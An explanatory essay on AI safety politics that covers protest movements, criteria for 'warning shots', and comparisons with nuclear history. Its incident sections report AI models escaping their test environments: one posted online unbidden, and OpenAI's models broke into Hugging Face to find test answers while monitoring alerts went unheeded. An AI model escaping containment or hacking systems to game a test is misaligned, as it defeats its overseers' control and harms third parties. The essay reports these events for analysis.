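Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously don't want a mass movement of either kind. The writer Anton Leicht argues that it would be swayed by simplistic ideas and push for unworkable policies, and that reasonable organisations would suffer by association with protesters who looked like cranks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that a broad alliance would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" with a poor understanding of the problem. Nguyen said the two sides could not agree even on the facts about data centres' water use.

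The alternative is to work from inside companies and governments. Transformer credits insiders with achievements including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. But President Trump cancelled the order, and the EU postponed much of its act. Insiders had no large group of voters who would punish a politician for undoing their work. Meanwhile, supporters of the AI industry set up a network of political funds with more than $100 million to spend on American elections.

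A mass movement might not have saved those measures either, and it would have been harder to control. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist associated with Stop AI allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Rogers told Transformer that a movement's most confrontational members can help it by drawing attention to the cause, or damage it, particularly if they turn violent. The public disliked Insulate Britain's tactic of blocking major roads, but Social Change Lab credits the group with making home insulation a much more prominent issue.

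### The size of the movement

Protests about advanced AI have grown quickly but are still far smaller than those of earlier movements. The table includes the largest nuclear freeze march for comparison.

| Date | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | Nuclear freeze, New York | 750,000 to 1 million |
| 2023 | PauseAI's first British protest | 2 |
| February 2026 | PauseAI, London | About 300 |
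| October 2026 | Irreplaceable, outside OpenAI in San Francisco | About two dozen |
| November 2026 | PauseAI, London | "Hundreds" to about 1,000 |

Supporters of the everyday approach see these numbers as proof that warnings of extinction do not mobilise people. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition against a proposed data center collected more than 1,800 signatures, six times the attendance at PauseAI's February march, though signing a petition is much easier than marching. The Irreplaceable rally also had one of the lowest turnouts, even though the group's concerns were much broader than extinction.

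Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has suggested that crowds are also small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If so, turnout may be low partly because of who has heard the message so far. Michael Trazzi found a brief PauseAI protest too easy to ignore and went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025. A hunger strike needs very few people, so it suits a movement that can't yet draw large crowds.

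*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI's own case for funding, puts more weight on being ready than on the size of its crowds. It argues that an organisation must already exist when a sudden opportunity comes, as Kingdon's followers say of policy solutions. By early 2026 PauseAI had coordinated a campaign across 12 national groups, but it had only enough money to last until October. The opportunity came in September, when British sign-ups surged. If the higher attendance estimate is right, the London rally two months later was more than three times the size of February's, so PauseAI had turned some of the alarm behind those sign-ups into protest.

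## AI incidents that served as warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Nobody was hurt, but within two months OpenAI was facing a Senate inquiry and letters from dozens of politicians. The previous winter, an attacker had used AI to steal hundreds of millions of records from the Mexican government, and American politicians had hardly reacted. The amount of harm doesn't explain the difference in political response.

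### What a warning shot would need

In August 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to work on more capable AI proposed eight criteria that an event should meet to change policy. The table applies them to a hypothetical pandemic that someone starts using a pathogen made with AI's help.

| Criterion | What it requires | A pandemic made with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a real chance of happening | Plausible, since AI could help more people do dangerous work |
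| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Doubtful: the disease could overwhelm governments while AI development continued |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Yes |
| Sudden | It happens too quickly for people to get used to it | Yes |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds it needs to change | Yes |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right | Doubtful: the link to AI may never come out |
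| Backlash | It makes people want to restrain AI rather than invest in it | Doubtful: AI might also help to develop a vaccine |
| Ready policy | A worked-out response exists, and people in a good position are arguing for it | Mixed: many of the available plans deal with pandemics rather than AI |

Attribution is the biggest difficulty in this case. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Even if they traced a new virus to a laboratory, that would not show whether whoever made the virus had consulted an AI model. The best evidence might be in an AI company's records, which the company might have deleted or might prefer not to reveal. A pandemic could therefore kill millions of people and lead to stricter rules for laboratories but not for AI.

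People might also draw the opposite lesson from the one campaigners want. *Will there be warning shots?*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, imagines AI companies responding to such an attack by insisting they must rush to build better AI for pandemic defence.

A list of eight criteria makes success look improbable. Suppose that an event has an 80% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all eight is

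0.8^8 ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. But there may be many such events. If there were ten, the chance that at least one met all the criteria would be

1 − (1 − 0.17)^10 ≈ 0.84

The 80% figure is invented, and the criteria are not independent, since a sudden event is more likely to make a strong impression. Still, the calculation shows that any given incident can be unlikely to change policy even if at least one of them probably will. The researchers concluded that an effective warning shot may well never come and that nobody should wait for one.

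### Incidents that drew little response

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its AI model, Claude, to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The news made front pages. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, the biggest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

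Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. AI did about three-quarters of the work. The attacker stole records, including those of taxpayers and victims of domestic violence.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a new model, had escaped its test environment and posted on public web pages without being instructed to. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that one researcher learned of an escape from an email the model sent while the researcher was having lunch in a park. Governments paid more attention to Mythos's skill at finding security weaknesses than to its escape.

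### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for millions of developers. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an automated attacker had entered its systems, and five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face said the attacker had reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, but it found no sign of changes to its public models.

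On 3 August, after an AI security incident, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). The same day, 15 Republican attorneys general told the company to preserve its records and stop such tests (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). A week later, 29 House Democrats sent a letter with 23 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

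In September a Senate subcommittee led by Republican Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with 16 more questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also began an investigation. In October CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The table compares this response with those to the earlier incidents.

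| Incident | Who was using the AI | Who disclosed it | Known harm | US political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign reported in November 2025 | Chinese state hackers | Anthropic | Several break-ins | A shared hearing |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | An unidentified attacker | Security firms | Hundreds of millions of stolen records | Hardly any |
| Mythos escape, April 2026 | Anthropic, in a test | Anthropic, in a 244-page document | None reported | Hardly any to the escape itself |
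| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, in a test | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Limited internal data and credentials | Letters, a Senate inquiry, state and FTC investigations |

### Explaining the difference

The break-in at Hugging Face was easy to describe. A Fortune reporter (2026) compared the company's 23-page account of it to a "sci-fi novel". An AI emailing someone who was eating lunch in a park also made a good story, but it had little effect in April.

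*What Makes a Warning Shot?* puts more weight on who reports an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both said that the summer's incidents mattered, but Anthropic had buried the Mythos escape in a long technical document, and the details of the Mexican breach came from less well-known security firms. This may explain why people noticed the summer's incidents, but it doesn't fully explain the political response. Anthropic had also publicised the Chinese campaign in November, and Congress did very little about it.

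The content of the companies' disclosures may matter more than the fact that they made them. In November Anthropic reported what foreign hackers had done with its product, whereas in July OpenAI admitted that its own test had led to a break-in. The admission left little doubt about who was responsible. Politicians could also question or sue OpenAI, an American company, while they could do little to a Chinese hacking group or an unidentified attacker. Anthropic was just as easy to question about Mythos, but at that time no other company had reported a break-in.

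A named victim was not enough by itself, since the Mexican agencies were also named. Hugging Face was unusually able to investigate and publicise what had happened to it, and it contacted the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret for long. In addition, the people whose records were stolen in Mexico could not vote in American elections, like the Marshall Islanders who petitioned against nuclear tests in the 1950s.

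The break-in by OpenAI's models surprised politicians much more than it surprised people who worked on AI. The models had found and used a previously unknown security flaw, which may be why officials concentrated on OpenAI rather than on Anthropic, whose review of its own records turned up three less serious break-ins. But an unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

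The break-in also came when officials were already paying more attention to AI. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) described a "regulatory spring" after the release of Mythos, and quoted a speaker at a conference in Dublin who said that the biggest event does not always lead to new rules, because timing and the way shocks combine also matter. The same break-in might have led only to a hearing if it had happened in November 2025. There are too few incidents, with too many differences between them, to tell how much each factor contributed.

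### What was already under way

Some of the political activity that followed the break-in had started before the break-in was public. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let the government order a shutdown. The sponsors cited the break-in as an example of the danger. But Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

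In 2025, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Blumenthal (2026) argued in a letter to OpenAI that the break-in showed the need for the bill. In both cases, politicians used the incident as a new argument for a bill they already had.

Officials had also scrutinized OpenAI before. A House subcommittee held a hearing on advanced AI and cybersecurity on 4 June, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Eight days later, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI over matters such as user safety and its handling of data, as TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety* reports. The break-in clearly prompted the August letter from 15 attorneys general, which was much more specific.

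The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, is harder to classify. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The website lists 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies, and later counts exceed 1,200. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

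The reason the statement gives is that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, which could make AI progress too fast to control. It does not mention the break-in, and such a large effort across rival companies probably began before 21 July. News of the break-in may still have persuaded some people to sign, or made journalists more interested in the statement.

### Congress in September

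Congress became much more active in September, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* says that the backlash against advanced AI reached a new high that week, after one former Anthropic researcher's warning. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) credits the researchers' warnings with reviving existing bills.

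The break-in and the warnings seem to have reinforced each other, and Hawley's letter to OpenAI cited both. Campaigners who warn of extinction usually have to rely on argument, but in September researchers could point to models that had recently escaped from a test. The warnings in turn gave politicians a reason to treat a break-in that did limited damage as a sign of something worse. It is hard to say whether either would have had much effect alone.

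The activity did not last long enough to produce a law before the November elections. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft would have required AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by 29 September.

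The House was about to leave for a six-week recess, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, did not want to "smother American innovation". According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly have passed before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Even at the height of alarm about extinction, the measure more likely to pass addressed a harm that voters could see on their monthly bills. By early December Congress had passed none of the proposed safety bills.

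### Trump and the company leaders

President Trump's first prominent comment on the September warnings came on 14 September, eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, when he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". In October he announced an AI task force, and in early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

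Trump's tone had changed more than his policy, and it changed too long after the break-in for the break-in to be an obvious cause. The researchers' warnings, polls showing widespread worry and an election campaign all came between the two. He had also signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI before July, so he was already interested in the subject.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. Axios reported that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, backed the call. In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes compulsory outside testing and government power to block risky training. It also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

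David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The leading companies can afford testing more easily than small competitors. But these calls also resemble biologists' 1974 warning about gene splicing, which was credible because it came from people who wanted to do the research.

OpenAI's own conduct changed only briefly. It slowed the release of a model after the break-in, but on 3 September it launched GPT-6 Astra. Blumenthal complained that, by OpenAI's own account, the new model would be harder for outsiders and employees to monitor.

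### Did the break-in change public opinion?

The polls give little sign that the incident changed many people's minds. In Pew's February survey, five months before the disclosure, 63% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in the survey Labow described in the autumn. The questions differed slightly, but a large change in opinion would probably still have shown up.

The incident may have had more effect on people who were already worried. PauseAI's British sign-ups surged in September, but this followed both the break-in and the researchers' warnings. Activists had also organised before either event. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) includes a photograph of a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 11 July, ten days before OpenAI's disclosure.

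### Is the idea circular?

Critics object that calling an incident a "warning shot" is already a conclusion about what it means. As with the near miss at Goldsboro, one person can see an incident as proof of danger, and another as proof that the danger is under control. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, many people found it funny. A promise to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot therefore commits someone to very little, because they can always decide that the latest incident was only a software fault.

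The eight criteria only partly avoid this problem. Observers can judge whether an event was sudden, or whether people blamed AI for it, without knowing what governments did next. But another criterion, a backlash against AI, is a large part of the political change that a warning shot is supposed to cause. Including it makes it partly true by definition that warning shots cause political change.

One solution is for politicians to say in advance what would change their minds. A legislator could promise to support compulsory outside testing if a model under test ever broke into another company's systems without being told to. The Hugging Face case would have met that condition in July 2026. Few politicians have made such commitments, and one who had might still have found a reason to treat the case as an exception.

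### An argument for more AI

OpenAI and Hugging Face also treated the break-in as a reason to use more AI in defence. On the day of the disclosure, OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender".

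Less than a week later, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed an alliance to build defensive tools with open models, which anyone can download and run. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the government not to ban such models. They could cite the experience of Hugging Face, which said it had detected the attack only with the help of a Chinese open model, after a closed one refused to assist (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*).

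The companies had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it may be partly right, since a hospital under attack would also want the best available defences. However, better defences at Hugging Face would not have kept OpenAI's models inside their test environment. Open models also worry many safety advocates, because users can sometimes remove the safeguards and nobody can recall every copy. Amodei opposed a ban on open models but asked for government tests of every model above a certain level of ability.

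Better defence and tighter control of testing are compatible, so the event could be a reason for both. But defence is easier for the industry to accept. Nvidia and its partners could start on it at once, while a rule on testing had to get through Congress.

### Rogue agents and careless companies

News reports often described OpenAI's models as "rogue". *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this word helps the company by presenting ordinary management failures as the independent acts of a machine. OpenAI set the models' goals, loosened the rules for the test and decided when to stop it.

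The timeline supports the charge of carelessness. An OpenAI team noticed models using the internet without permission on 26 May. A monitoring alert followed on 27 June, but staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, the company made partial repairs and resumed work two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 10 July. OpenAI shut down the last active copy on 29 July, 64 days after the first sign of trouble.

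The public record depends heavily on what OpenAI chose to release. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, investigated the incident, but Blumenthal cited reports that OpenAI had limited them to one week of data. Outside researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts by AI agents on an abandoned German website. They could find the posts only because the site was public.

In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), the three say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

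Officials have so far blamed OpenAI despite talk of rogue agents. Hawley called the company's handling of the test "reckless", and the 15 attorneys general wrote that it had "unleashed" a model without reasonable controls. Describing the agents as rogue may also have helped attract the officials' attention, since a story about poorly supervised software would probably have made fewer headlines. That description poses a greater risk in court, where OpenAI could argue that nobody could have foreseen what its models would do.

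A company can be negligent even if its models behave in unexpected ways, just as a zoo is responsible for an escaped tiger. The more important disagreement for policy is whether competent management would have been enough to control the models. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled its models, which suggests that governments could do a lot by enforcing existing law. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for preparation for human-level AI, told Booth that companies should improve containment but that even the best practices may eventually fail. If so, penalties for carelessness would not be enough, and governments might have to limit which models companies build.

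## Comparing AI with nuclear technology

People who write about AI often look for lessons in the history of nuclear technology, which is dangerous and which governments have restricted. Campaigners have reason to do the same, since much of what we know about mass protest against a technology comes from the movements against nuclear weapons and reactors.

### What 43 works take from nuclear history

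Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, and sorted them by the problem they address:

- **Early control.** These works study the years around 1945, when some physicists tried to keep their research secret and diplomats discussed putting the bomb under international control.
- **Rivalry between great powers.** One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, adapts the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because each could destroy the other. No country would try to dominate the world with AI, because its rivals could sabotage the attempt.
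- **International bodies and treaties.** Many of these works discuss an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
- **Domestic safety rules.** For example, an AI developer might have to show in advance that certain risks were below a set limit, as the nuclear industry does.

None of these groups is about protest or public opinion, so the review offers more to diplomats and regulators than to campaigners.

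Critics say that the two technologies differ too much for the comparison to help. A warhead is a physical object with one purpose, while AI is software with thousands of uses, and experts disagree much more about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. The analogy provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe exactly how the two cases differ. It can also show what to avoid. Many of the works conclude that a copy of the IAEA would fail, because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Some suggest tracking the specialised chips that AI needs instead, although chips give off no radiation to detect and a trained model can be copied and moved as a file. Finally, because American officials once seriously proposed giving up the bomb, a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as fantasy.

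Under this defence, a nuclear policy counts as a lesson whether or not it would work for AI, so it is hard to see what could show that the comparison was useless. Hatz also included only works that make recommendations based on nuclear history, which probably left out people who had studied it and found nothing to recommend. A stricter approach is to ask which features of nuclear technology each lesson depends on and whether AI shares them.

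### Warheads, reactors and chatbots

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten ways AI resembles nuclear weapons and ten ways it differs from them. Most of these points concern governments. The table below compares features more likely to affect protest and treats nuclear weapons and reactors separately.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical spectacle | Fireballs and ruined cities | Nothing in normal use; explosions at Chernobyl and Fukushima | Nothing for most harms |
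| Known victims | The people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and people exposed to tests | About 30 early deaths at Chernobyl; nobody can identify most later victims | Individuals, such as the targets of deepfakes; no mass deaths |
| Means of detection | Radiation monitors, seismometers and satellites | Radiation monitors | Mostly companies' own records and tests |
| Latency | Seconds for the blast, decades for cancer | Days to decades | Minutes for some cyberattacks, years for many other harms |
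| Sites to protest at | Bases, test sites and factories | Power stations | Data centers and company offices |
| Everyday benefits to users | None, apart from any protection through deterrence | The same electricity that other plants supply | Direct benefits for over a billion people |
| Private profit | Contractors sell to governments | Utilities sell power under close regulation | Companies lead development and compete for customers |
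| Point of no return | The launch of a missile | Long-lasting contamination, though other reactors can still close | The release of a dangerous model, or a permanent loss of control |

The most important difference for campaigners is probably that so many people use AI themselves. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s never had to ask its supporters to give up something that helped them with their homework or their job.

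Widespread use of AI has not prevented widespread worry, though, and it is a bigger obstacle to a ban on chatbots than to a pause on more powerful models. A ban would take away something people already have, while a pause would let them keep today's chatbots, just as a nuclear freeze would have let both sides keep their existing weapons. People usually mind losing something they have more than missing an improvement they have never seen, although a patient hoping that the next model will help find a cure might feel differently.

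AI users can also influence companies by no longer buying their products, which nobody could do with nuclear warheads. American shoppers stopped buying CFC spray cans, but they had harmless alternatives, while someone who boycotts one AI company will probably switch to another.

Private profit makes AI development harder for governments to stop than early nuclear development was. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. In the early decades of nuclear technology, governments funded and controlled the research, so they could end it if they changed their minds. To stop AI development, a government would have to restrain companies that have investors to satisfy and money for lobbying. The profit motive can also slow a technology's spread. American utilities stopped ordering reactors when new ones no longer made financial sense.

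According to Makrehchi (2025) in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, AI resembles nuclear technology mainly in its risk of irreversible disaster and differs mainly in how fast it spreads. Building a bomb requires rare materials and large factories, whereas anyone with suitable computers can copy a published model. Waiting to learn from a disaster is therefore risky, because by then the dangerous model may be on thousands of computers.

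### The claim that AI needs a disaster

Several prominent people nevertheless expect governments to control AI only after a disaster. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has repeatedly described a conversation with the head of a leading AI company, whom he does not name. According to Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the executive thinks governments won't step in until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considers that the best case, because the alternative is a much bigger, possibly irreversible catastrophe later. Russell told the same story to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster.

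Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, makes a milder version of the claim. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He meant an AI-powered attack on energy systems that causes a huge power failure from which the world could recover, and he thought it "may be enough" to make people pay attention.

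*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress towards global rules may be politically possible only after a crisis.

Spelled out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Competition prevents any one company or country from stopping by itself.
2. Governments will not restrain AI because of warnings alone, since acting costs them more politically than waiting.
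3. A visible disaster would make waiting more costly than acting.
4. Governments would respond by restraining AI rather than by building more of it.
5. The disaster would be small enough, and come early enough, for the restraint to help.

The claim about competition is the easiest to support. Russell says the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does.

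Warnings are sometimes enough to prompt regulation. American authorities restricted gene splicing and CFC spray cans without proof of injury, and the European Union passed its AI Act without waiting for a catastrophe. Warnings alone seem less likely to produce binding international limits on the most powerful AI models. Chatham House describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible" at present because of geopolitical rivalry, weak institutions and the power of private companies. But countries agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol without proof of injury.

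Chatham House cites Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis as cases in which governments acted only after a visible failure, although experts had long understood the risk. It also warns that crises have not reliably led to good rules. The treaties after Chernobyl, for example, did not make any reactor safer.

There is little evidence to support the hope that an AI disaster would be bad enough to frighten governments but limited enough to leave them able to respond. Chernobyl was both, but nobody can ensure that an AI accident would be. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), by a law professor and a computer scientist, draws the opposite conclusion from Russell's executive and urges governments to start building an international AI agency now.

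The historian Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, doubts that governments would respond to an AI disaster with restraint. He puts the chance of some kind of disaster at over 90%, but fears that even one comparable to Hiroshima would not unite humanity against the danger, because companies would still be competing for profit, and the United States and China for power. One way to test this is to look at how governments responded in the years after Hiroshima.

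### From Hiroshima to the arms race

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 demonstrated the danger of nuclear technology very vividly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the bombings briefly made radical proposals respectable, and how those proposals failed.

In 1944, before the bomb had been used, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about controlling it together. Churchill replied that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. After the bombings, scientists who had worked on the weapon formed campaign groups. About thirty of them went to Washington in the last three months of 1945 to lobby politicians, and others wrote articles and spoke on the radio.

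In March 1946 a government committee produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted. It proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The plants would be in many countries, so that no country would gain too much if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its own bombs at the end of a gradual process.

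President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. On 14 June Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had made the plan tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could veto this in the Security Council. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States still had its bombs.

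Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. His proposal kept the Security Council veto. Each government was asking the other to take the first big risk. In December the American plan received ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended its chances of adoption.

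People could fear the atomic bomb and still want their own country to keep it rather than put it under international control. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the bomb's secret, although 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway. In October, only 17% supported control through the Security Council, while 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use the bomb.

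Governments reacted in a similar way. The bombings led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb project and Britain to restart its own. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. A hundredfold increase in ten years means that the total doubled about every

10 / log₂(100) ≈ 1.5 years

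Fear of the bomb also led some people to call for war. Bertrand Russell, a philosopher better known as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war before the Soviets had their own bomb.

A vivid harm can prompt a race as well as restraint. But the Baruch Plan is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe think it failed for several independent reasons. Stalin was unlikely to accept foreign inspectors under any plan, and many American officials expected to keep their lead for years, so a better-designed proposal would probably have failed too. The shock of Hiroshima was not enough to overcome a severe rivalry, but a similar shock might still achieve something between countries that trusted each other more.

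Sources draw different lessons for AI policy from the failure. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity. Hatz cites research with a narrower explanation, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If that explanation is right, China might object in the same way to an American proposal to halt AI development while American companies are ahead.

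The bombing of Hiroshima led the US Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission within a year. International limits took much longer. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has pointed out that a test-ban treaty came only after 18 years (Al-Sibai, *Former Google CEO Warns AI Could Endanger Humanity Within Five Years*). By then, fallout and the Cuban missile crisis had given governments more reasons to sign one.

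Governments may draw opposite lessons from Hiroshima and Chernobyl, which people often mention together as possible models for an AI disaster. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed an enemy city as its owners intended, which gave other governments a reason to want the technology, whereas the Chernobyl reactor failed and harmed the country that had built it. If a government used AI to black out an enemy's cities, military leaders elsewhere would probably want the same ability. Voters would be more likely to demand controls if an American company's model blacked out American cities by accident. Hinton's power failure could happen either way. Even an accident may not lead only to restraint, since companies cited the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason to use more AI in defence.

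### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

The security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack think a sudden explosion is the wrong model for harm from AI. Their *Today's AI Threat* (2024), published by CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, responds to a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that comparing AI with the immediate effects of nuclear weapons encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous.

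They suggest nuclear winter, with its indirect and uncertain effects, as a better comparison. They argue that AI is already disrupting systems that societies depend on. Disinformation spreads distrust, social media algorithms increase polarisation, and fake images and recordings weaken people's shared sense of what is real.

The essay's comparison with nuclear winter suits harms that are indirect and hard to trace. If most of AI's damage is of this kind, people waiting for an AI Hiroshima may never see one. The comparison fits the timing less well, because a nuclear winter would begin with an obvious event, a war, whereas distrust can grow for years without a clear starting point. It is hard to tell how much of today's distrust AI has caused, because people distrusted politicians and the press long before chatbots. The essay also came out two years before the Hugging Face break-in, which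 showed that AI incidents can be sudden too.

Nuclear winter would harm even the country that started the war, and an AI system that nobody could control would likewise endanger whoever built it. This resemblance may matter more for policy, because a general would find a bomb much less attractive if it also ruined his own country's harvests. A government that believed AI posed this kind of danger would have less reason to race. But in 1946 most American officials saw the bomb mainly as an advantage, and many governments now see AI the same way.

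### Which protest lessons carry over

The freeze campaign's most useful idea for AI campaigners was to demand that both sides stop. This answered the objection that the Soviet Union would get ahead, and it suits an industry whose leaders say they would stop only if their rivals did. A mutual halt would still require a way to check that everyone had stopped. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI, so an agreement between them could cover most of it if inspectors could keep track of the chips.

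Preparing a proposal in advance also seems as important for AI as it was for nuclear technology. Ten months passed between Hiroshima and Baruch's speech, and in that time a spy scandal and disputes over Europe and Iran damaged relations with the Soviet Union. The treaties after Chernobyl came faster, partly because the drafters had existing guidelines to work from.

Scientists can again be influential messengers. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton and 400 other scientists called for a global body to contain AI in October 2026. The atomic scientists' experience suggests that AI scientists should also pay attention to who negotiates. Oppenheimer and others shaped the American plan, but they could not stop Truman from giving it to Baruch, who changed it. They also spent much of their energy on a separate fight over whether civilians or the military would run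 atomic energy at home.

Other methods that worked for anti-nuclear campaigners relied on features that AI lacks. In St Louis, volunteers could measure fallout by collecting baby teeth, but outsiders can measure many of AI's harms only if companies share their records, voluntarily or by law. Freeze campaigners could show what a single bomb would do to a town by drawing a circle on a map. An AI campaigner could describe the same town after a month without electricity, but would first have to convince the audience that AI could cause the outage.

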